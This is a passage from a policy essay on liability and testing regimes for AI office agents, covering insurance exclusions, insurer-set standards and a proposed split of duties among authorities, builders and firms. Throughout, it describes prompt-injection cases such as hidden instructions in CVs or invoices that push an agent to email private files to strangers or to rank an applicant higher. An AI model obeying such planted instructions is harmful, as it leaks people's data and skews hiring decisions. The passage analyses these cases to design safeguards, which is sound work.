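Insurers can impose conditions without a law by refusing to cover companies that ignore them. Some have responded to AI mainly by drafting exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. An exclusion this broad doesn't reward a company for making its agent safer, because it applies however well the agent has been tested.

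A few specialist insurers do set conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers insurance for agents alongside its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes outside tests of hostile inputs and tool calls, with technical tests every quarter. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before covering it and can pay if the system later performs well below the assessed level. These insurers have an incentive to test for the right things because they lose money if they don't. But they choose conditions that lead to claims against their customers, so they have little reason to test for a leak if employees can't claim for it.

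Insurers also have to worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 10,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 leak. If the leaks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling about $10 million, and the number won't vary much from year to year. If all the firms use the same model and an attacker finds a hidden instruction that works everywhere, the insurer could face 10,000 claims totaling $1 billion. Insurers will probably keep excluding such events or limiting what they pay, so insurance can't replace a public minimum.

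### A divided scheme for the office agent

The work could be divided as follows:

| Part | Who is responsible | In the office case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public minimum | An authority defines it, and an independent laboratory tests it | No document from a stranger can make the agent send private files to an address that a human hasn't approved |
| Tested envelope | The builder, using the developer's results for the model | Recruitment from one folder of CVs, with published failure rates |
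| Declaration of local conditions | The firm | Staff files connected, CVs arriving from strangers, one manager using the agent |
| Reports of new conditions | The firm tells the builder, which tells its other customers and the authority | A CV triggered a blocked email to a stranger |

The minimum conditions set by a public body would cover a few dangerous combinations of inputs and permissions, whatever the agent's advertised purpose. They would include an agent reading a supplier's invoice that contains hidden instructions, a case the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover. A laboratory could test much of this minimum cheaply by submitting forbidden emails directly to the email tool and checking whether it blocks them.

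In its stated operating conditions, the builder would replace "for any office task" with a list of the uses it had tested. To include recruitment, it would have to test the agent on CVs designed to manipulate it and on a separate sample for each group of applicants. The agent could still attempt other tasks, but it would only be allowed to read files and draft text.

A small firm couldn't write a useful declaration from scratch, but the agent's software could draft one from the firm's settings and ask the manager to correct it. The software could then compare the declaration with the envelope and disconnect the staff files while the agent is reading CVs.

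If the hidden instructions still made the agent try to email a stranger, the email tool would block the message and report it. A single firm might see one CV with hidden instructions a year, but a builder with 10,000 similar customers would see about 27 a day. The builder could therefore identify a new kind of attack and warn its other customers long before most of them encountered it.

Payment for failures could be divided the same way. The builder would pay for failures in conditions covered by the public minimum or its own envelope, and could recover money from the developer if the model had performed worse than the developer claimed in its documents. The firm would pay if it had deliberately bypassed a limit. The builder should also pay by default for failures in conditions that nobody had listed, because it can look for such conditions across all its customers and include the cost in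 its price. Someone would then be accountable even when everyone had followed agreed practice.

### Where the scheme is weak

Builders may do only what the public minimum requires. If the tests are published, they may train their agents to pass those tests. The laboratory could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, but the minimum would still leave out many harms. In the office case, it would prevent the leak but wouldn't stop a hostile CV from moving its author to the top of the shortlist.

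The declaration could easily become another form that people approve without reading. Worse, a builder might use a mistake in it to blame the firm. One safeguard would be to ignore any mistake that the software could have detected. For example, the firm shouldn't lose protection for forgetting to mention that the staff files are connected, because the software can check that. The firm's answer would matter when a file contains medical notes under a misleading name, which the software can't check.

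Like thorough testing, reporting creates evidence that victims could use against a company, so some companies would avoid it. American aviation has a partial solution. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use their reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. An AI authority could likewise promise not to fine a company on the basis of its own prompt report. But it shouldn't hide the underlying logs from injured people, so companies would still have some reason not to report.

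Frequent updates could overwhelm the laboratories. If each of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index were updated once a month, the laboratories would have to run 360 tests a year. With 3,000 small builders each releasing a monthly update, they would have to run 36,000. The authority could exempt small builders, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules aimed only at large developers may miss smaller firms. Automated tests of the tools would probably be affordable for everyone, but a full assessment of recruitment would not.

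The envelope also depends on the agent's software identifying the task correctly. If the software mistook a request to rank applicants for a filing task, reduced permissions would prevent some damage, but the agent could still draft a shortlist while working outside its recruitment limits, and the manager could act on it.

Testing is even harder when agents from different companies interact. Suppose a firm's agent asks a recruitment agency's agent for references, and the firm rejects an applicant because the reply contains a false accusation. Both agents may have been working within the conditions set for them, and both companies may have declared their connections accurately. A default rule could make either builder pay compensation, but neither could have tested how the two agents work together without access to the other's agent.
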